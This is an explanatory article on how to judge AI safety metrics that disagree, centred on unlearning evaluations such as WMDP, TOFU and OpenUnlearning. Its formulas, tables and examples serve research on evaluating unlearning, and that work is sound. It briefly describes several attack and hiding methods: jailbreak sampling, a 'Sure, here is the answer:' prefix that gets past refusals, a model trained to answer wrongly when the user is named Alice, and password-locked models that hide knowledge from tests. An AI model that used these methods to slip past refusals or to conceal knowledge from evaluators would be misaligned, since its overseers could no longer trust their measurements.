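# How to evaluate AI safety metrics when they disagree

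## What safety metrics measure and why they disagree

A safety metric is a procedure for scoring an AI model, or a tool applied to one, on a property that matters for safety. One metric might score how much knowledge of dangerous pathogens remains in a model, and another whether a written explanation reflects what the model computed. Several metrics usually exist for the same property, and they often give opposite results for the same model. Deciding which one to trust requires testing the metrics themselves, which researchers call meta-evaluation.

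One clear example is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The training examples to remove are called the forget set, and all the others are the retain set. The ideal result is a *retain model*, which is trained from scratch on only the retain set. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers edit the finished model instead and need a way to tell whether the edit worked.

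The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) interprets the scores in the standard way, with lower accuracy meaning better forgetting and 25% being the level of pure guessing. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and scored the results on the biology questions. One method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to assign lower probability to the texts it should forget. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on those texts toward a random vector. Accuracy was 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU, so by this test both methods worked about equally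 well.

Fan and colleagues then had the models write out their answers. One question was about a risk of obtaining virus particles during genome synthesis, and the original model correctly answered "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". Both unlearned models chose a wrong letter in the multiple-choice version. In the written version, the NPO model produced "@nate" repeatedly, and the RMU model produced a fragment about something being "added by someone". Neither response looks much like that of a model that has lost only its knowledge of virology. Over the whole question set, the two methods' written answers scored quite differently, even though their multiple-choice scores matched.

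The damage also spread beyond the forget set. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the NPO model scored 0.46 and the RMU model 0.60. NPO also fell well behind on tasks that require writing, such as following instructions and solving school math problems. NPO and its relatives generally did best on forgetting alone, but when Fan and colleagues also counted what the models could still do, that family came last of three and RMU's came first.

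### From a property to a number

Breaking a metric into steps helps explain how one set of models can support such different conclusions. Someone starts with a property (the model no longer has this knowledge), picks a task that should reveal it (exam questions), collects the model's outputs, and turns them into a number. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe similar steps, which they take from measurement theory in the social sciences. They object that many studies go straight from a vague word like "safety" to datasets and percentages without defining what the percentages are supposed to estimate.

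The link from property to task can fail before any model is tested. WMDP comes with texts for developers to remove, on the assumption that models learned the tested knowledge from them. *SHRED* (2026) checked this by searching the texts for the longer content words in each correct answer. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions had a match, compared with 92.9% of the biology questions, and many of the biology matches were coincidences of vocabulary. These figures are rough because keyword search misses paraphrases. Still, they mean that a true retain model, one trained without those texts, might still answer many of the questions correctly, and that a method which lowers accuracy to 25% may have removed more knowledge than intended.

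The next step is from task to outputs, where the form of the answer matters a great deal. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) put an optimized string of characters before each WMDP biology question, a known way to draw suppressed knowledge out of an unlearned model. Accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, but 26.3% when they let the model write and checked the text. The first result suggests that the model still had the knowledge, and the second that it had lost most of it. In another comparison, they tested whether a short prompt could bring out the right answer. Compared with the original model, unlearning with NPO made this slightly harder when the answer was a letter, but tended to make it easier when the model had to write the answer out.

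The outputs must still be converted to a number. Fan and colleagues scored written answers by entailment. A second model judges whether each answer implies the correct one, and the score is the share of answers that do. A string of "@nate" implies nothing, so it counts as perfect forgetting, as would a polite "I don't know". (The test was also less open than its name suggests, because two sample answers in the prompt, in the style of "C. tiger", steered the model back toward the listed options.) The entailment score catches knowledge that multiple choice misses, but separate writing tasks were needed to distinguish a model that had forgotten from one that had broken.

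### Four causes of disagreement

When two metrics disagree, the cause is usually some mix of random noise, different properties measured under the same name, differences in what each metric fails to detect, and mistakes. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ.

**Random noise** is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and a temperature of zero is supposed to remove it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same prompt flipped between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and still 7.8% at zero. A single run per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more runs gave 98% reliability. Using a finite set of questions also adds noise. The WMDP biology set has just under 1,300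 questions, so an accuracy near 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.012, and the gap between NPO's 0.28 and RMU's 0.27 could easily be chance. More runs and more questions reduce this kind of disagreement but not the other three.

Two metrics can appear to disagree because they measure **different properties under one name**. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records how each one defines its metrics. "Accuracy" means correctly labelling prompts for moderation in one benchmark, giving correct short factual answers in another, and obeying explicit rules in a third. A "safety score" can mean that the model leaked no forbidden information, or it can be a weighted grade for medical safety. Refusal rates are more confusing still, because a higher rate is better in benchmarks that count refusals of harmful requests and worse in those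 that count refusals of harmless ones. Solanke also found metrics with different names that come from nearly the same pipeline. One benchmark reports safety, helpfulness and the two jointly, all from the same keyword matching on the same paired cases, so the three scores provide less evidence than they seem to. Solanke did not use a program to count the repeated names, so the catalogue shows that these collisions happen but not how common they are.

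Attack success rate is how often a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, succeeds, but two scores with that name can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The lower-scoring jailbreak had one response per request. The higher-scoring one had 392 (eight samples under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for judgment. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had reached 0.88 on that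 model, under a somewhat different judge.

Shared external definitions would help resolve these disagreements, but most benchmarks lack them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% (79) explicitly ground their definitions or stand-in measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat such counts as indications of a trend. Citing a regulation doesn't make a metric good, but without some external definition, two teams that both measure "toxicity" have no common standard to appeal to when their results differ.

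**Different blind spots** arise when two metrics do aim at the same property and each misses a different part of it. Many metrics rely on a judge, often another language model, to decide which outputs are harmful, and a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still be unfair to one. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Suppose that on one system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. On the other it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 0.46. The systems are equally unsafe, and the whole gap comes from the judge. A larger sample would only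 make people more confident in it.

A more troubling example comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. These models are about as close to a retain model as anyone is likely to get for this kind of knowledge. The paper compared them with models trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on multiple choice, but filtering looked slightly better when the options weren't shown together and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer separately. If multiple choice measures knowledge, then the models trained on the material contained less of it than models trained on data with most of it removed. It seems likelier that multiple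 choice misses knowledge that is present but suppressed. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no biological threats in it, quickly undid the circuit breaking but added no such knowledge to the filtered models.

**Plain error** is a flaw that a metric's makers would fix once somebody pointed it out. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can score far above chance without knowing any biology. The researchers then dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model gets a worse safety score for answering a harmless request. Of the set's ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities,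 they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly fine.

### Scoring a metric when the truth is known

Suppose that someone does know which of six models have the dangerous knowledge. A metric gives the three that have it scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three that lack it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each model that has the knowledge with each model that lacks it makes nine pairs. The model with the knowledge has the higher score in every pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.5. The metric orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, and 8/9 is about 0.89.

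That number is the AUC (area under the curve, named after a graph that yields the same value). It is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the property scores above a randomly chosen model without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures *metric faithfulness*, which is how well a metric separates models that have a property from models that lack it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show where to set the cut-off between safe and unsafe. In this example, no cut-off sorts all six models correctly. With so few models, AUC is also sensitive to small changes, since reversing one pair moves it by 0.11.

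Often there are no yes-or-no labels, only two rankings to compare. Spearman correlation measures how well they agree, from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two metrics rank four models identically except that they swap the top two, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. One of the rankings can come from a *validation criterion*, an outside standard against which to check the metric. If both come from metrics, a high correlation shows only that the metrics agree.

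The AUC example included the true labels of its six models, but real models don't come with labels. People use metrics for hidden knowledge because they can't tell by looking at a model whether the knowledge is gone, yet they need to know this to check the metric. One solution is to test metrics on models built to have a known state, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) does for unlearning metrics. Using the metric's own assumptions to decide the true labels makes the validation circular.

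For some properties, it is unclear even what test examples to build. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because each one would need a confident label of "deceptive" or "honest". They discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be trying to make Alice believe something false, but they think it more likely that it has a trained reflex with no aim behind it. If a deception detector does not flag this model, we can't tell whether the detector is right until someone establishes what the model was doing.

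## Testing whether unlearning metrics detect knowledge

Nobody knows exactly what a model learned from trillions of words of web text, so *OpenUnlearning*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark, uses made-up facts. It taught the facts to some copies of a small language model and not to others, then tested whether twelve metrics could distinguish the two groups. It also ran the metrics on about 400 models that had gone through real unlearning methods, to test whether compression or retraining changed the scores.

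### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 put most of the birth years in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could guess answers like these without having learned them. So the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew words for the titles from a list of real books. A model should then be able to learn about the authors only by training on this dataset, called TOFU.

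*OpenUnlearning* uses the version of TOFU in which the forget set covers 20 authors, or 400 questions, and the retain set covers the other 180 authors. The model is Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. TOFU tests models on the same questions it trains them on, which can inflate scores, so the researchers reworded the questions for testing.

### Two pools of thirty models

All the models in the *positive pool* were trained on the retain set and the facts about the 20 authors. The facts came as the original questions and answers for some models, as paraphrased answers for others, and as long Wikipedia-style biographies for the rest.

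The models in the *negative pool* never trained on those facts. Some trained only on the retain set. Others also trained on the forget-set questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities. These additions make the test harder. A model trained on wrong answers has seen the authors' names and the typical phrasing of an answer, so a metric that responds only to familiar names or phrasing will wrongly score it as having the knowledge.

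The researchers trained each of the six versions at five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights). They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after five passes through the data and another after ten. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 models per pool. They scored every model with every metric, with higher scores meaning more knowledge, and computed

metric faithfulness = AUC(m(P), m(N))

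where m(P) and m(N) are a metric's scores on the positive and negative pools. With 30 models in each pool there are 900 pairs to compare, so an AUC of 0.79 means that the metric puts about 190 pairs in the wrong order.

The 900 pairs provide less evidence than 900 independent pairs would, because half of the models are earlier copies of the other half, and ten models in each pool share the same training data. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

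The labels also record what a model was trained on, which may differ from what it learned. A small model trained on the biographies for five passes at the lowest learning rate may have learned few of the facts. If a metric correctly gives that model a low score, the metric's AUC goes down.

### What the metrics compute

One of the invented authors is Carmen Montenegro. A TOFU question asks which genre she mostly writes in, and the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

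The version of **ROUGE** used here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's written answer in the same order. If a model writes the correct answer but ends it with "Romance", it matches eight words out of ten and scores 0.8, although it got the only fact wrong. Maini and colleagues measured an average ROUGE score of 0.36 for Llama 2 7B before it had trained on any of the invented authors. ROUGE's AUC on the two pools was 0.79. A variant called Jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's answer with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past a refusal, and its AUC was 0.83.

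**Exact Memorization** measures the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct answer that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones. A model with no knowledge of Montenegro can still get many of these right, because phrases like "in the genre of" are easy to predict. Its AUC was 0.90.

**Extraction Strength** measures how much of the answer someone has to supply before the model can finish it without a mistake:

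ES = 1 − k / |y|

where |y| is the length of the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly. Counting words instead of tokens, a model that knows Montenegro's genre might need only her name, which gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A model that doesn't know it might need everything up to "Historical" before it adds "Fiction", which gives 0.1. Predictable phrasing earns nothing here unless the model also gets the fact that follows. The AUC was 0.92.

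**Probability** is the model's average probability per token for the correct answer. It reflects both the model's knowledge of the fact and its familiarity with that style of sentence. Maini and colleagues note that two retain models can give the same answer different probabilities just because they were trained with different random seeds. The metric's AUC was 0.82, but only 0.71 for a version that uses a paraphrased answer.

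**Truth Ratio** reduces this problem by comparing two sentences of the same form, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and the same sentence with "Romance":

Truth Ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

Truth Ratio divides the correct answer's probability by the sum of the correct and wrong answers' probabilities. Both probabilities are averaged per token, so longer answers aren't penalized. If the correct answer's probability is 0.6 and the wrong answers' is 0.2, the ratio is 0.75, and a model with no preference gets 0.5. Maini and colleagues originally divided the wrong answers' probability by the correct one's, and used the result to compare an unlearned model with a retain model. *OpenUnlearning* changed the formula to measure knowledge directly. The new version's AUC was 0.95, the highest of the twelve metrics. The pools may have helped a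 little, since some positive models trained on paraphrased correct answers and some negative ones on wrong answers, the two kinds of text Truth Ratio compares. However, the researchers generated the training texts separately from the test texts.

**Membership inference** tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Training on a text usually makes it easier to predict. The simplest version, LOSS, measures the model's average prediction error on forget-set answers and on answers about newly invented authors that no model has seen. Its score for one model is itself an AUC, the chance that a forget-set answer has a lower prediction error than an unseen one. A model that never trained on the forget set should score about 0.5.

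The other three versions measure familiarity differently. ZLib divides the error by the text's compressed size to correct for repetitive text. Min-K uses only the least probable tokens, and Min-K++ first adjusts each token's score for how predictable that position was. The four versions separated the pools with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93. They are hard to use outside a benchmark because they need unseen text that closely resembles the forget set.

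### Stress tests for a verdict

The stress tests in *OpenUnlearning* build on *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, in which Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared five simple metrics, including ROUGE, Exact Memorization and Extraction Strength. They scored unlearned models on each metric before and after four manipulations. They used jailbreak prompts, retrained the models briefly on the forget set, replaced 5% of the tokens in the reference text with random ones, and tried to read answers from the models' middle layers (*probing*). For each metric, they computed the correlation between the scores before and after. Extraction Strength was the most robust by this measure, and they recommended it.

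A high correlation shows that a metric is stable, but a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues could not check for this because they had no models whose knowledge was already known. Relearning is also an awkward test of stability because it puts knowledge back into the model, which should change a good metric's score. Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and argued that jailbreaks and probing should count for more because neither changes what the model knows. But Extraction Strength did only about as well as Exact Memorization and perplexity (a measure based on probability) under jailbreaks. It did clearly better only under probing and relearning.

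*OpenUnlearning* added the two pools and changed the stress tests. It treated jailbreaking as a metric instead of a stress test, since anyone can try a prompt without changing the model's weights. It added compression alongside relearning as a way of altering the model, and used a retain model to estimate how much relearning should change a score. The tests used models unlearned with eight methods, including NPO and RMU, which had led to very different written answers on WMDP.

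**Relearning.** The researchers trained each unlearned model on the whole forget set once, and did the same to a retain model. The retain model is learning the facts for the first time, so its score should rise too. If the unlearned model's score rises much more, it probably still had some of the knowledge. The formula compares the two increases:

R = min(Δ_retain / Δ_unlearned, 1)

Suppose both models start at 0.1, and the retain model reaches 0.3 while the unlearned model reaches 0.5. The increases are 0.2 and 0.4, so R is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The metric loses points because it initially gave the unlearned model the same low score as a model that had never learned the facts.

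**Quantization** makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely, here with 4 bits instead of 16. It adds no information about the forget set, so any knowledge that appears afterwards must have been there before. The researchers tested only models that had gone through unlearning at a low learning rate. Quantization has the most effect on these models, probably because unlearning moves their weights so little that rounding can move them back.

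The score for this test should be

Q = min(m_before / m_after, 1)

If a metric's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after quantization, Q is 0.5. If the score stays the same or falls, Q is 1.

The formula printed in *OpenUnlearning* is less clear. It divides m^b by m^a, and the passage on relearning just above it defines *a* as before and *b* as after. Under those definitions, a score that doubled would give 2, capped at 1, so a metric would get full marks for the failure the test is meant to catch. This formula and the paper's formula for a probing test work only if *a* means after and *b* means before. The relearning formula gives the same result either way because the signs cancel.

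*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) supports this correction by restating the quantization formula as the score before quantization divided by the score after. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the test to models that handle images, fixes the direction another way. It divides the score after quantization by the score before, but uses a scale where higher means more unlearned. The two versions penalize the same change by different amounts. If a knowledge score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the first version gives 0.5. On the second version's scale, the same change is a fall from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives 0.75.

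Both robustness formulas penalize score changes in only one direction. Lee and colleagues note that quantization can lower a model's ROUGE score by damaging its writing, regardless of what knowledge it retains, and that the original formula doesn't penalize this drop.

The robustness tests leave out models that lost more than 20% of their utility, which is how well they answer questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model. For each metric, the tests also leave out models that the metric doesn't score as unlearned, using the cut-off that best separated the two pools, because developers most need to trust a metric when it indicates that unlearning worked. Each metric is therefore tested on a different set of models, chosen partly by its own scores, which may introduce circularity. Dropping the utility requirement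 made the quantization results worse.

### The scores

*OpenUnlearning* combines the results with the harmonic mean, which for two numbers is

HM(a, b) = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean of two scores is closer to the lower one than their ordinary average is. Truth Ratio scored 0.92 on quantization and 0.43 on relearning, so its ordinary average is 0.68 but its harmonic mean is 0.59. The researchers first take the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores, then of that result and the faithfulness score. For Extraction Strength, the robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.68 combine to 0.79, which combines with a faithfulness score of 0.92 to give 0.85.

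| Metric | Metric faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
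| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction Strength ranks first because none of its scores is very low. Truth Ratio separates the pools slightly better but does much worse on relearning. When it indicated that a model had forgotten the facts, one pass over the forget set typically raised that model's score by roughly more than twice as much as the retain model's. LOSS and Min-K have nearly the same problem with quantization, where 0.48 means that the model's score about doubles. Someone who looked only at the pools would choose Truth Ratio, LOSS or Min-K, and might then conclude that a model had forgotten the facts when quantizing it was enough to change the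 result.

Extraction Strength also ranked first in the test by Wang and colleagues, which used different models and a different measure of stability. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both studies used TOFU. In later tests, BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first for Chen and colleagues, and a metric based on internal activations ranked first for Lee and colleagues.

The overall scores look better than they should because pure guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, not zero. *OpenUnlearning* says that combining the scores guards against metrics that return the same number for every model. Such a metric would tie on every pair, so its AUC would be 0.5. If its robustness counts as perfect because its score never changes, its overall score would be the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 1, or 0.67. It would then match Min-K and beat LOSS and Min-K++, despite containing no information.

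Rescaling the AUC to 2 × AUC − 1, so that guessing counts as zero, would fix this. Extraction Strength would still be first, at about 0.81. Paraphrased Probability would drop from a tie for third place to the bottom, next to Min-K++, at about 0.54. Its overall score depends heavily on its 0.98 for relearning, which means little when the metric poorly distinguishes models that learned the facts from those that didn't.

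### A test that nothing could fail

The researchers also probed the model by turning the activations at layer 11 of 16 into words, using an output layer they had trained on the retain set. A metric would lose points if an unlearned model looked no more knowledgeable than a retain model before probing but more knowledgeable afterwards.

Eleven of the twelve metrics scored 0.99 or 1.0, and Min-K++ scored 0.83. These results are weak evidence about the metrics, because the probed models answered so badly that they scored low whether or not they had learned the facts. The researchers left probing out of the final scores.

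Wang and colleagues' probe works better, but they trained it on the whole TOFU dataset, including the forget set, so it could have learned some of the answers itself. A correct answer then doesn't prove that the knowledge came from the model. Training the probe only on the retain set avoids this problem, but the probe may then be unable to read knowledge that the model still has. Without a usable probing test, the final scores depend entirely on how models behave after compression or retraining.

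### Models that hide what they know

The two pools contain models that learned the facts and models that never did. In practice, developers use these metrics on models that learned the facts and were then trained not to reveal them. That training may remove the knowledge or only suppress it, as circuit breaking seemed to do in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

No model in the positive pool was trained to hide its knowledge. The models trained on biographies come closest, since they have to answer questions about facts they never saw in question form. Two of the eight unlearning methods train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Such a model's written answers would share little wording with the correct ones, so ROUGE would tend to group it with the negative pool even if it still had every fact. A high AUC on the pools doesn't rule out this mistake.

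The negative pool may even encourage a similar error, treating wrong answers as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Some models in the pool were trained on wrong answers and don't know the right ones, so a metric does better if it gives low scores to models that answer wrongly. But AltPO, another of the eight methods, trains a model to replace the correct answer with a plausible false one. Its models' outputs would look much the same, but the correct answer might still be recoverable.

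The robustness tests help because they use real unlearned models. If knowledge comes back after quantization, the metric was wrong to indicate that it had been removed, and evaluators can conclude this without knowing in advance whether the model still had it. A lack of change is much weaker evidence that the metric was right, because quantization has the most effect after unlearning at a low learning rate. A model unlearned at a higher rate could retain knowledge that quantization doesn't reveal.

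Using the same metric before and after can also reward a metric that misses knowledge. Suppose quantization restores enough knowledge to raise the probability of the correct answers but not enough to change what the model writes. A membership inference score would rise, and the metric would lose points. ROUGE would not change, so it would get the full score despite failing to detect the knowledge both times. This could explain some of the gap between ROUGE's 0.93 on quantization and the 0.48 for LOSS and Min-K. We can't tell how much from the published scores, because nobody knows what knowledge each unlearned model retained.

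Relearning has a different weakness, which is that it can make recovered grammar look like recovered knowledge. Unlearning often makes a model produce nonsense on forget-set questions in particular, and the 80% utility rule misses this because it covers only other questions. One pass over the forget set could teach such a model to write normal sentences again. Its ROUGE score would jump, because much of a typical answer is standard phrasing. The retain model would gain less because it could write those sentences from the start. Truth Ratio and Extraction Strength should be less exposed to this problem, since standard phrasing contributes less to those scores.

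Testing metrics on models with hidden knowledge would be more direct, but it's hard to be sure that a model has any. Researchers could teach a model the facts and then train it to refuse, but that is already an unlearning method, and they wouldn't know how much knowledge it had removed. They could instead train a model to withhold the facts unless the prompt contains a password. If the model reliably answers correctly with the password, it still has the facts, and a good metric should detect them without the password. This would test only one way of hiding knowledge, and other unlearning methods might hide it differently.

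Developers could also check for hidden knowledge by retraining every model instead of using metrics. *OpenUnlearning* notes that this takes extra computing power and access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. The paper suggests keeping such tests for a final audit before release.

The results come from one small model that learned a few thousand invented facts in a short round of extra training. A large model's knowledge of virology comes from many overlapping sources and may be harder to remove or measure. The twelve metrics also don't include multiple-choice accuracy or the entailment score that Fan and colleagues used, so the benchmark can't be used to decide which of the two to believe when they disagree about NPO and RMU.

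## How test design changes which unlearning metric wins

Extraction Strength ranked first among the unlearning metrics tested in *OpenUnlearning*. Two studies from 2026 used the same two criteria, faithfulness and robustness, and got different winners. Lee and colleagues ranked their own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, first. Chen and colleagues, who work with models that handle images, ranked BLEU first. Some of this disagreement arises only because no study tested all three winners. But all three studies tested ROUGE and Truth Ratio, and the scores for those metrics vary too. ROUGE's overall score is 0.70 in *OpenUnlearning*, 0.46 in Lee and colleagues' study and 0.92 in Chen and colleagues' study.

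### Measuring knowledge by patching

The twelve metrics in *OpenUnlearning* use only a model's outputs, while the Unlearning Depth Score uses the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one model into another at the same layer and position, then run the second model's remaining layers.

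The score requires a full model trained on everything, a retain model, and the unlearned model being tested. It covers only the words that state the fact, such as "Historical Fiction" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro. The full model always receives the patch.

Lee and colleagues first patch in the retain model's hidden state at layer *l* and measure how much worse the full model becomes at predicting the fact:

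D_ret(l) = (1/T) Σ [s_t − s_t(ret, l)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the fact, s_t is the log-probability that the full model normally gives to token t, and s_t(ret, l) is the log-probability after the patch. A large drop means the full model's hidden state at that layer contains something the retain model's lacks. Layers with a drop above 0.05 count as holding the knowledge. For a typical fact, about 11 of the model's 16 layers qualify.

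They then patch in the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives D_unl(l), and divide:

E(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ret(l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If unlearning removed the fact, the unlearned model's state should do as much damage as the retain model's, and E(l) should be near 1. If the fact is still there, the full model can carry on as usual and E(l) should be near 0. The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers that hold it:

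Depth Score = Σ D_ret(l) × E(l) / Σ D_ret(l)

A model's score is the average over all the facts.

One of their examples is a model that learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retain model's hidden state lowered the log-probability by 1.299 per token, which cuts the probability to about 27% of its original value. The unlearned model's state lowered it by only 0.299, to about 74%. E(13) is therefore 0.299/1.299, or 0.23. The Depth Score across all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge seemed intact.

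The *logit lens* gave the opposite result, scoring 0.801 on the same kind of weighted ratio, close to complete erasure. It skips the remaining layers and uses the model's final output step to convert a middle layer's hidden state directly into word probabilities. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift or rotate hidden states so that the output step no longer decodes them, although the skipped layers could still correct this. As this explanation predicts, the two methods disagreed at the middle layers and agreed exactly at the last layer, where no later layers remain.

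Models trained without 10% and 50% of the forget set scored 0.153 and 0.496, respectively, so the score tracks how much of the forget set a model never saw, at least for models that have not gone through unlearning. Developers who have no retain model can skip the first step and average D_unl(l) directly. This version ranked 150 unlearned models almost identically to the full version, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994, but its scores have no fixed upper limit.

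However, an average can hide large differences between question types. One model trained on "I don't know" answers scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. Because the score is capped at 1, it also can't distinguish a model that forgot a fact from one with badly damaged hidden states.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to patching into a model that already knows the fact. That model's later layers might supply the fact themselves, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the patched state carried it. *TULIP* instead patches in the other direction, from a full model into a retain model. The retain model predicted 61% of the forget-set tokens correctly on its own and all of them with the patched states. Success at the last layer would mean little, since the retain model has almost nothing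 left to compute there. But in many cases the patch worked from a much earlier layer onward, and the retain model could not have added facts it never learned.

The Depth Score partly answers this objection by using the retain model as a baseline. The full model's later layers are the same in both steps, and they don't supply the fact when given the retain model's state. But a low Depth Score shows only that a model that knows the fact can complete it from the unlearned model's state. An attacker with only the unlearned model doesn't have those later layers, so the 0.209 is good evidence that unlearning left traces of the fact but weaker evidence that anyone could extract it.

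### Penalizing falls as well as rises

Lee and colleagues tested the Depth Score and 19 other metrics on pools built to the *OpenUnlearning* recipe, but changed how they scored robustness. The original rules give full marks when a knowledge score falls, even if quantization has merely damaged the model's writing. The replacement penalizes movement in both directions:

Q = 1 − |m_after − m_before| / (m_after + m_before)

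R = 1 − |Δ_unlearned − Δ_retain| / (|Δ_unlearned| + |Δ_retain|)

Q is for quantization. R is for relearning and compares the changes in the unlearned and retain models. Two examples show what the new Q does:

| Knowledge score before and after quantization | Original rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 falls to 0.20 | min(0.40/0.20, 1) = 1.00 | 1 − 0.20/0.60 = 0.67 |
| 0.40 rises to 0.80 | min(0.40/0.80, 1) = 0.50 | 1 − 0.40/1.20 = 0.67 |

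The new rule penalizes halving and doubling equally. It is stricter on falls, as intended, but more lenient on rises. A rise is more dangerous for a developer because it exposes knowledge that the metric had missed. The original rule suits someone deciding whether to release a model, and the new one suits someone who wants a stable measure for comparing unlearning methods.

Lee and colleagues obtained these results:

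| Metric | Overall | Metric faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| ZLib, relative to retain model | 0.790 | 0.870 | 0.704 | 0.745 |
| Probability | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Min-K, relative to retain model | 0.786 | 0.891 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
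| Exact Memorization | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| LOSS, relative to retain model | 0.778 | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.663 |
| Min-K | 0.774 | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
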